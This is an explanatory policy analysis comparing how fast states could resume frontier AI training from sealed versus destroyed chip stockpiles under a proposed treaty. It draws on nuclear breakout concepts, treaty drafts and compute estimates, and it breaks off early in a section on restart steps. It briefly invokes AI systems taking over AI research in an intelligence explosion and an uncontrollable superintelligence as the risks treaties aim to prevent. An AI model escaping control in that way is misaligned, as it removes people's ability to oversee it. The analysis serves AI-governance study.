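# Breakout time from sealed stockpiles of AI chips compared with destroyed ones

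## What breakout time means for stored and destroyed AI chips

AI chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Several researchers have drafted agreements under which states would stop training models above a certain size. Such an agreement would probably leave its members with more chips than they could use for permitted work. They could either seal and monitor the surplus or destroy it. A natural way to compare these options is by breakout time, which is how long a state would take, from its first forbidden step, to complete a stated amount of training computation. There seem to be no published measurements of how quickly a large sealed stockpile can be returned to use, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence.

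### What it takes to train a large model

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a common measure, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real runs reach only part of a chip's peak speed, a share called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a run of Grok 4's size would take one H100 about 40,000 years, or 100,000 H100s about five months (own calculation).

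Memory is also a limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs 25 H100s just to hold it (own calculation).

The chips also have to work as one machine. Training adjusts a model's parameters in a long series of small steps. In each step, every chip does part of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others before the next step can begin, so slow connections leave chips idle. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the number of chips needed for frontier development in the thousands. They also point out that chips joined by low-bandwidth cables could still run finished models but could not really train large ones with 2025's algorithms. Their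 paper, which contains a draft treaty, was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence.

A state that has all the chips still cannot train a large model if it lacks the servers, network, power, cooling or software that make up the rest of a training cluster. Servers, mounted in racks, often hold eight chips each. Switches, cables and optical parts form the network fabric, which connects the chips within and between racks. Substations and power supplies feed the racks, and pumps and chillers carry the heat away. Software divides the model among the chips, saves progress and works around failed parts.

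### Where the term comes from

"Breakout" is a term from nuclear arms control. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a March 2015 Washington Institute paper by a former senior safeguards official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the common definition of breakout time: the time required to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon.

Breakout time depends heavily on what a state already has in store. Before an interim agreement in 2013, estimates for Iran were two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran then had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, a level that takes about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The 2015 deal capped the stockpile and the number of working centrifuges, and the Obama administration's estimate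 rose to about 12 months. A sealed stock of finished chips resembles the 20 percent uranium because most of the work has already been done.

Inspectors use a related quantity, conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* estimates it at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for material in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center cites the agency's rule that detection time should roughly correspond to conversion time. If a state can convert material in ten days, yearly inspections will usually detect the conversion too late. Similarly, the sooner stored chips could be training again, the more often inspectors need to check them.

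The agency bases these figures on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every conversion plant exists, the state has tested its processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are ready. Estimates for chips also need an assumption about how much the state has already prepared. Breakout time will be far shorter for a state that has an empty data centre with a live power connection than for one that has to start building on a bare field.

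The Arms Control Association is wary of relying on breakout figures, for reasons that also apply to AI. The figures measure capacity, not intent. By June 2020 the estimate for Iran had dropped to between three and six months, yet US intelligence saw no decision to build a weapon. The estimate also covers only the time needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb, and former US officials thought the remaining work could take about another year. Similarly, a state that has spent 10^26 FLOP has a trained model, which may or may not be the dangerous kind that the treaty is meant to prevent.

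The threshold for breakout is harder to set for AI than for nuclear weapons. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. For AI, Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous abilities. They define breakout time as running from the moment a group starts trying to create a superintelligence to the moment it succeeds. That is the time people care about, but no one can calculate it. The time needed to reach a stated amount of training compute is a poorer proxy for danger, but it can be calculated.

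### The steps and the clocks

A breakout begins with a state's decision, which may leave no trace. The state can then spend months on preparations that break no rule, such as adding power to a permitted data centre or training technicians.

Next the state needs chips, and sealing and destruction differ most at this step. A state with a sealed stock can break the seals and have its chips as soon as trucks deliver them, or immediately if the racks were never moved, while a state that destroyed its stock has to manufacture, buy or smuggle in new chips.

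Installation means putting the machines in a hall with enough power and cooling, and cabling them together. If there is no such hall, someone has to build one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest build of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, and that the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. Those are commercial projects with willing suppliers. A state under sanctions might well take longer, though a government that treats the project as a wartime emergency could perhaps build faster.

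The next step is start-up, when engineers test the machines, replace what has failed and get the software to run across the whole cluster. The computing begins after that. These steps can overlap, so adding up their separate durations overestimates the total time. For example, builders can pour concrete while a factory makes chips, and the first block of racks can start training while technicians are still cabling the rest.

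For sealed chips, the part of this sequence that matters is restart time, which runs from breaking the seals until the stored chips run a large training job. For destroyed chips, it is rebuild time, which runs from the decision to replace them until the replacements run such a job. The starting points differ because a state without chips has no seals to break. As a result, lawful preparation counts towards rebuild time but not restart time, which makes breakout with sealed chips look somewhat faster than it would if both times were measured from the decision.

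Warning time runs from when other governments first detect preparations to the end of the breakout. The response window is the time they have left to act effectively once they have confirmed a breach. Suppose satellite images show new work at a substation in January, inspectors confirm broken seals in March, and the training run ends in June. Warning time is five months. The response window is three months at most, and less if sanctions or sabotage take weeks to work.

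Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the response window into a formula. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower, which have both paused development. If the follower secretly starts again, the leader has to find out and get its own programme moving before the follower draws level. The window is

w = T − ℓ

where T is the time the follower needs to catch up and ℓ is the time the leader needs to restart. Unless the pause is due to end first, the leader stays ahead only if the delay in detecting the breach, plus ℓ, is shorter than T. In Gan's illustrative figures a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause. A year into the pause it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Detection ten months after the breach is soon enough at the beginning and too late a year on.

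Those numbers would not hold under a treaty that takes surplus chips out of use, because Gan assumes that installed computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The formula is still useful because ℓ is also a restart time. A state that has destroyed its chips is slower to cheat, but also slower to resume training if another state cheats. Gan sets ℓ to zero in the worked example, which assumes that the leader can restart instantly. That is far too optimistic for stored chips, and even more so for destroyed ones.

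### What sealing and destruction can mean

Sealed storage means keeping chips unpowered under seals, cameras and inspection, so that inspectors would notice if any were removed. A country with chips in sealed storage could be very close to having a working cluster or quite far from it.

Chips are closest to a restart when the racks are switched off where they stand. Under MIRI's draft, if inspectors cannot establish what a set of machines is doing, the owner must power them off, and inspectors or approved devices keep checking that they stay off. The network fabric, cooling and grid connection all remain in place. To restart, the owner would only have to break the seals, switch the power back on and fix whatever had broken in the meantime.

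Alternatively, the owner can move whole racks or servers to a warehouse. The wiring inside each machine survives the move, and recent designs have a lot of it. Nvidia's NVL72, for example, joins 72 accelerators within one rack. But the state loses the network between racks, and the move separates the racks from their hall, which the state may have kept empty or leased to someone running ordinary web servers.

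Inspectors could go further and have the accelerator boards removed from their servers and stored apart from the processors, switches and power supplies. A state that seized the boards would then have to find or build machines that fit them. How much time each storage arrangement adds is an empirical question, and it makes little sense to give a restart time for sealed chips without specifying the arrangement.

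Under MIRI's draft treaty, a broken or surplus chip still counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction. This guards against a state reporting broken chips as destroyed and repairing them later. Owners may destroy chips only by approved methods and under oversight, and they need permission to salvage or resell components.

Even if every chip is certified as destroyed, the buildings, substations and cooling plants may survive, leaving a state with only the chips to replace. Whether the chip factories survive matters more. The supply chain depends on very few firms. Scher and colleagues put the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC at around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. If those firms keep working, rebuild time depends on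 how many chips a state can order or divert, and how fast. If the parties dismantle the supply chain along with the chips, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding the necessary infrastructure "might take a decade or more", a judgement for which they show no calculation. Their own draft keeps both chips and factories, under monitoring.

### A million chips as the test case

This comparison uses a reference stock of one million H100-equivalents held by one state. An H100-equivalent is a unit for counting mixed chips by computing power, equal to the power of one H100. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic use, has about 700,000 of these units and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At the same ratio, the reference stock would need about 1.6 gigawatts (own calculation), more than a typical large nuclear reactor supplies. Stocks of older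 chips would need a different amount.

The reference stock of a million H100-equivalents would be large for one site but modest for a great power. It is roughly a twentieth of the 20.2 million or so that chipmakers had sold through 2025, as estimated in *Largest AI Data Center*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, so either country could plausibly have a surplus of this size. They also report that the amount of new capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, so a million may look small by the time anyone signs a treaty.

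Such a stock could far exceed the training limits in MIRI's draft. States would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP and get approval for it, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. For further training of models that predate the treaty, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP. Any set of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose these numbers to fit together. Using faster 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10^24.

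Today's largest models far exceed that limit. Grok 4 used about 500 times the banned amount, and Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. Another user replied that the largest may still have used more. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If research continues during a treaty, a state breaking out would need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability.

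If a state ran the whole reference stock in one cluster at 40% utilisation, it would reach the 10^24 limit in about 42 minutes and match Grok 4's run in about 15 days (own calculation). The 15-day figure is probably too low, because no known cluster is that large and utilisation may fall as clusters grow. But the order of magnitude fits what real sites can do. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated in December 2025 that the largest data centre at the time could complete more than 20 runs the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 in a month.

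For a state with the full stock running, the computing is a small part of breakout time, so nearly all of the delay has to come from getting the chips and making them work. But with only 1% of the stock, or 10,000 chips, a state would cross MIRI's limit in about three days and need four years to match Grok 4 (own calculation, same utilisation). To enforce MIRI's limit, inspectors therefore have to account for almost every chip, whereas a run on Grok 4's scale would require the state to bring back a large part of the stock.

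## The case for destroying the chips

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their AI chips once AI reaches some level of capability. People often object to deals between the two countries because neither could check whether the other was keeping its word. Greenblatt replies that some promises are much easier to check than others. Inspectors need to confirm only once that a chip has been destroyed, but to know whether a state is using a working chip to advance AI, they have to monitor what the chip is computing for as long as it works.

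Greenblatt claims only that destroying the chips would help and would be fairly easy to verify. He thinks a comprehensive agreement would probably be better if the parties carried it out well, because people could keep using the chips for safety research or ordinary business.

### Nothing left to restart

Sealed chips stay out of use only as long as someone guards them, which requires inspectors to keep coming back and the host government to keep letting them in. If relations collapse, the government can expel the inspectors and send trucks to the warehouse the same day, so the protection is weakest when other states most need it. Destroying the chips removes that option, both for the government that agreed to the treaty and for a later one that never wanted it.

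Destroying 90% of the reference stock would increase the computing time for a training run of Grok 4's size from about 15 days to about five months (own calculation).

Forethought, a research organisation, raises the same worry in a different setting in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A is a proposed US–China deal under which states would hold back AI software but go on building chips. The "dry tinder" is the computing power that would be available if the deal failed. Forethought fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. Plan A estimates that ten times as much computing power would make such an explosion about five times faster. Under the plan, computing power grows roughly a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks.

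Forethought discusses chips that states would add, but the argument also applies to chips they already have. If the relation holds in reverse, destroying 90% of the world's chips would make an intelligence explosion about five times slower (own calculation). The factor of five deserves little weight because it is an estimate about something that has never happened. The claim that destroying chips would slow an intelligence explosion is more believable than any specific figure.

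Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Greenblatt refers readers to a related post by Kokotajlo called "Cull the GPUs", but in Plan A Kokotajlo uses destruction as a penalty instead of a first step. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says that if the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres they had built since signing it. Everyone would then be roughly where they started, with their sealed reserves intact. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without starting a world war.

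Forethought doubts that a government that caught its rival cheating would carry out a threat to wreck both sides' data centres. That would immediately cause enormous harm to its own citizens and companies, and the government could join the race instead. It might hesitate for days, which could be too long. This is a good argument for destroying surplus chips at the start, while the parties still agree, because then nobody has to carry out a threat in a crisis. But Forethought also expects people to be very reluctant to destroy such valuable hardware, and they would be just as reluctant on the day the treaty is signed. Forethought would prefer to stop building more hardware.

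### The chips that inspectors miss

States can destroy only the chips that they declare or that inspectors find. Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within about 5%, which would be enough for a basic version of the deal. He doesn't expect states to start hiding chips until fairly late, so normal business records should exist.

One reply to Greenblatt points out how much harm a 5% error can do. Suppose a deal requires a state to destroy 90% of its chips, but the other side has failed to count 5% of them. The state keeps the 10% that the deal allows plus the uncounted 5%. That makes 15% of the original stock, half as much again as intended. (The exact figure is 14.5% if the state destroys 90% of the counted chips only.)

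Missing chips matter more when the cut is deeper. The table applies the same error to the reference stock, so 50,000 chips are left uncounted. Its figures are based on the state joining all its remaining chips in one cluster at 40% utilisation (own calculation).

| Agreed cut | Chips left if the count is right | Chips left if the count misses 5% | Computing time to match Grok 4, count right | Computing time to match Grok 4, count misses 5% |
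|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 525,000 | 29 days | 28 days |
| 90% | 100,000 | 145,000 | 146 days | 101 days |
| 99% | 10,000 | 59,500 | 4 years | 8 months |
| 100% | 0 | 50,000 | never | 10 months |

A miscount can also upset the balance between the parties. Deliveries since 2022 suggest that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If the United States has seven million H100-equivalents, China has one million, and both destroy 99% of an honestly counted stock, the United States keeps 70,000 and China 10,000. If China hides 5% of its stock, it keeps 59,500, and the United States loses most of its lead (own calculation).

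Sealing wouldn't solve this, since inspectors can't seal chips they haven't found. But an honest state that had sealed its chips instead of destroying them could reopen its stock after discovering the fraud.

### How well anyone can count

The same critic doubted that governments could get within 5%, citing a 50% disagreement about how many AI chips Huawei would make in 2025. The critic's source was *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. An earlier IFP paper, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), contains the underlying numbers and converts them into equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's flagship chip at the time. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 146,000 B300s, and Bloomberg expected 95,000. Three other estimates extend the range down to 40,000.

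The gap between the SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg estimates is about 190,000 H100-equivalents (own calculation, using the paper's conversion rate). That is nearly as much computing power as all the H20s (the cut-down chips Nvidia made for China) that IFP thinks existed by the end of 2025. For 2026, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall to 62,000 B300-equivalents, while Bloomberg expected it to rise to 160,000.

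Counts of individual chips differ even more. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports a US official's assessment that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 in 2025. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis projected 805,000. These figures may not measure the same thing, because Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's calculations, and Huawei can turn stockpiled dies into finished chips later if it has enough memory for them. Adamson and colleagues estimate that 2.9 million dies were enough for 290,000 B300-equivalents, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (own calculation). That is more than the reference stock, and a treaty that counted only finished chips would leave out any dies Huawei hadn't yet used.

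Smuggled chips are another gap. Adamson and colleagues cite an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024.

American chips are easier to count, though outsiders still make sizeable errors. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model based on Nvidia's revenue and prices gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the total at six million, but he was counting the two dies in each chip separately. That makes three million chips, so the model was about 15% too low. Other chipmakers disclose less about their sales than Nvidia does.

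All of these are outsiders' estimates of what companies produce or ship. Inspectors with access to sales records and buildings should be more accurate. Even a large error in counting Huawei's chips would be smaller relative to China's total stock, because Chinese developers have trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips. Kokotajlo estimated in an interview with 80,000 Hours that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. If inspectors missed only the other 1%, a 90% cut to the declared chips would leave 10.9% of the total stock (own calculation), which seems tolerable.

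Distrust of chip records may be harder to fix than errors in them. Greenblatt's critic suggests that China could reasonably refuse to believe records that American manufacturers created and the American government shared, and the United States could likewise doubt Chinese records. Governments negotiating in a hurry would have little time to resolve this. Greenblatt wants them to start now, by tracking chips more carefully and finding ways to prove to each other how many they have.

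### What the economy would lose

Destroying chips means losing expensive hardware. By Huang's figures, Nvidia earned about $25,000 for each chip of the H100's generation, so a million would have cost about $25 billion, excluding most of the equipment around them (own calculation from the numbers in Epoch AI's account).

In the discussion of Greenblatt's proposal, one participant suggested looking at START and New START, the treaties that limited US and Russian nuclear arsenals. Another called this a bad analogy because even very old GPUs can do some useful civilian work, while a surplus warhead has no economic use except as a source of uranium that can be diluted into reactor fuel. That is a fair point, and it is why Greenblatt prefers a comprehensive deal if the parties can manage one.

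The chips' civilian value is a much weaker argument for sealing them, though, because a chip in a sealed warehouse does no civilian work either. Sealing only preserves the option of using the chip later, which loses value as better chips appear. IFP finds that recent generations have stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years, and expects that period to shorten now that Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year. Old chips would hold their value longer if the treaty also stopped anyone from making better ones.

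### Why some would close the factories too

If the factories keep running, a state can buy or make more chips. Adamson and colleagues estimated American firms' 2025 output at 13.9 million H100-equivalents, enough to replace the reference stock in under four weeks, while Huawei would have needed between two and seven years (own calculation). Equal cuts would therefore set Huawei back much longer than American firms. Forethought similarly concludes that, under Plan A's penalty, the parties would have to destroy the factories as well, or the cheating state could quickly rebuild.

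David Krueger, an AI researcher, accepts this and would dismantle the supply chain for computing power, including both the chips and the factories that make them. In April 2026 he argued that people overlook this option when they assume governments must either monitor everything everyone does with dangerous AI or let it spread and hope that terrorists don't use it to make bioweapons.

Krueger thinks this is feasible because the supply chain is so concentrated. TSMC depends on ASML's machines, and ASML depends on lenses from the German company Zeiss. Much of TSMC's knowledge is spread across its team, and Krueger says this is why Chinese industrial espionage has failed to reproduce it. Presumably much of that knowledge would disappear if the team broke up. Governments might have to monitor former staff to make sure they weren't starting again in secret, but Krueger says this would fall far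 short of mass surveillance.

To soften the economic loss, governments would buy out the companies and pay people who handed in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. The payments might also help with the counting problem. Krueger adds that consumers would lose little besides AI itself if a decade of progress in AI hardware were undone, since phones and laptops haven't improved much lately. But AI itself would be a very large loss for the many people and businesses that rely on it.

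The plan would lengthen breakout, because a state would have to rebuild an industry before it could replace its chips. But it would also be much harder to agree on. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and the resistance to scrapping whole factories would be far greater. Krueger answers that waiting could be worse, because governments might drift into mass surveillance as dangerous AI gets cheaper, or panic after a disaster and start bombing data centres.

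A treaty would also have to specify which factories to close. Krueger admits that governments might have to include older technology, and that this gets harder the further back they go. Adamson and colleagues assume that China's advanced chip production remains at the 7-nanometre level, several generations behind TSMC's best. The United States would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that closed only the factories using ASML's most advanced machines, because China's factories would keep running and would then be among the best in the world.

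Dismantling the industry also makes any hidden chips more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 GPUs matters little when tens of millions exist, but it could be decisive if almost all the others were gone, especially if its owners keep finding better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, 50,000 hidden chips could do as much after three years as 1.35 million could at the start (own calculation). Progress would probably be slower than that with so few chips left for experiments. Even so, a state that had destroyed all its chips and closed its factories would have few ways to respond.

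## The case for keeping chips in sealed storage

A state with a sealed reserve could respond to a rival's hidden cluster. Suppose the rival secretly runs 50,000 H100-equivalents for a year before being discovered. A state with a million H100-equivalents in sealed storage could match that year of computing within about 18 days of getting them running (own calculation), while a state that had destroyed the same number would first have to replace them.

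Two detailed proposals would keep large numbers of chips, for different reasons. MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors monitor the chips so that people could keep using today's AI. Under Plan A, the US–China deal in *AI 2040*, each side would also set some chips aside in case the deal failed.

### Gathering the chips

MIRI's draft would have governments bring every cluster above the 16-chip limit, and the vast majority of all AI chips, into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their machines into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors could then monitor what the chips were computing or, if nobody could use the chips safely, confirm that they were off.

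Scher and colleagues want to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI, so under their draft inspectors would first establish whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Many chips would never go to a warehouse, which partly answers the complaint that stored chips do no civilian work.

Some of the switched-off chips might be used again later. MIRI's drafters think that gathering chips in monitored sites is currently the only feasible option short of destroying them all, because today's chips have such limited security features. They expect that developing on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state's attempts to cheat undetected would take two to five years. Fitting them to existing chips might then take another year or two. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, estimates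 one to two years for the equipment that would monitor data centres under the plan.

If the shorter estimate is right, a chip that has to sit idle when the treaty begins could be doing permitted work while it is still fairly modern. If the longer one is right, it could be seven years older by then and out of date for frontier training, though it might still be good enough to run older models. Better monitoring won't bring a surplus chip back into use if there is no permitted work for it to do.

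Sealing can also start sooner than destruction. MIRI's drafters think that governments could find the largest data centres in days or weeks, since sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide. Intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth of that size, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips might be very difficult to locate. In one staged version, states would have ten days to declare and centralise the largest sites, and another 30 days for sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents. The stages would give a dishonest state more time to hide chips, but governments could seal what they had found while still arguing about the total, and reverse any mistakes. They would presumably want to settle the argument before destroying any chips.

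MIRI's draft keeps destruction as an option in case a state persistently violates the treaty, and gathering the chips makes them easier to destroy. A treaty's members can destroy sealed chips later but can't undo destruction, which is a reason to seal first. But this option is useful only if other states can reach the chips in time. Gathering chips also helps an owner who wants to cheat, because the chips are already in one place, possibly in a hall with power and cooling.

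### What Plan A holds in reserve

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China make their deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its six authors, proposed that the two countries destroy some of their chips.

Plan A lets both countries keep building data centres. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an alignment method might work well but need ten times as much computing power, and that developers with plenty of chips could use it. The drawback is the build-up of chips, the "dry tinder" that worries Forethought, which compares it to a city that stops a fire outside its gates while filling up with highly flammable buildings. Plan A's designers put the chance that such a deal breaks down or badly degrades within ten years at about half, so they had to plan for what would then happen to the hardware.

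One proposal is for the parties to threaten to destroy each other's new data centres, which its proponents call "mutually assured compute destruction". The parties could put the data centres in third countries, or design the new chips to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival government. Kokotajlo would use both methods, because governments might suspect that someone could hack the codes.

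The two sides would then fall back on "cold storage", stocks of chips that they had agreed to set aside and exempt from the threat of destruction. Forethought reports that these stocks follow the balance before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. Working data centres in 2040 would be split much more evenly, at 35%, 20% and 45%. The parties could also make a collapse less dangerous by adding to the reserves, such as with large numbers of chips built to run only one of the safer models.

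The phrase recalls mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers and an earlier idea about AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The proponents of MAIM think it already describes relations between the AI powers. Plan A would make this kind of threat part of a treaty, with governments agreeing in advance on what each side could destroy and what it would keep.

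Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat to destroy its rival's data centres. It argues that fear of retaliation would discourage the government, just as it keeps the United States from launching nuclear weapons at Russia. Kokotajlo replied that the consequences ought to be severe, so that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff, and that a government would accept them to prevent something it feared more. But he conceded that governments might hold back if they thought a dangerous project would probably turn out fine.

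Cold storage makes it a little easier for a government to decide to destroy both sides' data centres, since it would still have some chips left. This helps China much less than the United States. China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much, and Forethought expects this to hurt China's chances in any race that followed.

### Signing, and living with the deal

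Astral Codex Ten explains that the two governments don't trust each other, so a deal has to be worth signing even for a government that expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. A sealed reserve helps meet that requirement by limiting what a government loses if the deal fails. A president could also tell voters and companies that the country still owned its chips. Scher and colleagues suggest offering smaller states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as an inducement to join, which governments can do only if they have kept some chips.

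A known reserve may also make governments less afraid of each other during the deal. Some of the pressure to race comes from not knowing what a rival could do if restraint ended tomorrow. Once inspectors have counted both reserves, each government can estimate this at least roughly. If both sides instead destroyed all their chips but kept their factories, their relative strength would depend on who could make new chips faster. American firms make chips so much faster than Huawei that China might well feel safer with a sealed reserve than with equal destruction.

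The United States and China would find it hard to agree on the size of their reserves. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Reserves in a ratio of ten to one in America's favor would preserve that advantage if the deal collapsed. Plan A compensates China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks these concessions are the most likely to make Washington refuse. Equal reserves would probably appeal to Beijing but be very hard to sell in Washington.

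### Do matched reserves cancel out?

The main objection to storage is that a reserve gives whoever breaks the seals first a head start. Defenders can reply that the other side also has a reserve and can unseal it as soon as it learns of the breach, so neither side gains an advantage.

This reply only addresses relative advantage. Matched reserves could help if the worry is that either China or the United States will overtake the other. But MIRI's main concern is that anyone at all will build a superintelligence that nobody can control, and opening a second reserve increases that risk because two states would then be training instead of one.

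Even on relative advantage, the reply assumes that both sides restart equally fast. A state finishes a training run after

restart time + C / (k × N)

where C is the computing the run needs, N is the number of chips and k is how much each chip does in a day. Matched reserves make the second term equal for both sides and leave the first alone. The table shows what happens if one state restarts in 30 days and the other in 90. Both restart times are invented for illustration. The run is the size of Grok 4's, at 40% utilisation, and both states break their seals on the same day (own calculation).

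| Reserve on each side | Computing time | Faster state finishes | Slower state finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 15 days | day 45 | day 105 |
| 100,000 | 146 days | day 176 | day 236 |
| 10,000 | 1,463 days | day 1,493 | day 1,553 |

With a million chips each, the faster state could complete four runs of this size before the slower one had started its first. The slower state would stay 60 days behind, because both sides compute at the same rate. With 10,000 chips each, a run would last four years, so the same gap would hardly matter. The reply is therefore weakest for large reserves, where computing is quick and the restart takes up nearly all of the time.

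The two states are also unlikely to break their seals on the same day. The state that breaks the deal picks the date, and it can have technicians, spare parts and a powered hall ready. Its rival can't begin its own restart until it has noticed the breach and decided what to do. If the breaker gets 60 days ahead this way, the result is the same as in the table, even if both sides stored their chips identically. A government that expects to be slower then has a reason to open its reserve at the first sign of trouble. Its rival knows this, which could bring back the fear the reserves were supposed to calm.

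Reserves that preserve the old balance of chips protect the stronger state against a surprise restart but do little for the weaker one. Suppose the United States has a million chips in storage and China has 100,000, the same ratio as in Plan A. If China gets its chips running 60 days earlier, the United States has done more total computing than China within a week of its own restart (own calculation). If the United States starts early, China never catches up.

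Giving rivals equal chips doesn't give them equal software either. Forethought fears that a state could cheat in its working data centres and smuggle out the trained model and new algorithms just before its rival destroyed the buildings. It could then load them onto its reserve chips. Kokotajlo accepts that nobody can really uninvent algorithms. If the deal collapsed after years of shared research, China might be behind in chips again but have caught up in algorithms.

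Negotiators could reduce these problems by requiring both sides to store their chips in the same slow-to-restart form, for example with the boards taken out of the servers and the racks dismantled. They could also agree to store only some of the chips each country had before the deal. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's best guess that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Destroying 90% of the chips and sealing the rest would therefore slow any race that followed and make a gap in restart times less important.

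The chips that inspectors miss again limit how far reserves should be cut. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If one state hid the other 1.5% of its stock, that would add 15% to a reserve of one tenth of the stock but more than double a reserve of one hundredth (own calculation). A moderate reserve on each side looks safer than either a huge one or almost none, provided that both sides can restart at about the same speed, which nobody has shown.

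### Where the two cases part

People who share the same aims could still disagree about whether to seal or destroy surplus chips, because the answer depends on several questions of fact:

- How long would a sealed stock take to become a working cluster? If the answer is a few days, sealing is little more than a promise. If it is most of a year, sealing gives much of the delay that people want from destruction.
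- Could a state get enough switches, cables and optical parts to connect the chips? A shortage would slow both restarting and rebuilding.
- How many chips, and how much of the equipment around them, would still work after years in storage?
- How fast could a state replace destroyed chips by making, buying or smuggling new ones? Destruction gains little if factories can refill the data centres within weeks.
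- How much training could a state do in the first year by each route? An early start with old chips might matter less than a later one with better chips.
- How much warning would other governments get, and would it be enough for them to act?
- What would happen the second time? Sealed chips can go back into storage after a failed breakout and come out again, and the people who restarted them once may be quicker at it.

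## How long sealed chips take to become a working cluster

The best evidence on how fast sealed chips could restart comes from companies building new clusters. xAI's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, include both the fastest frontier build, at about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site, at 12 months. A state with sealed chips could skip some of that work, and how much would depend on what else it had kept.

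### The steps of a restart

Breaking the seals takes hours. The state then has to truck the racks to their hall, unless they are still there. If the reference stock of a million H100-equivalents consisted of H100s, it would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, or about 1,250 truckloads at 100 servers a truck. If it consisted of Nvidia's newer GB300s, it would be about 400,000 chips in 5,500 racks (own calculation).

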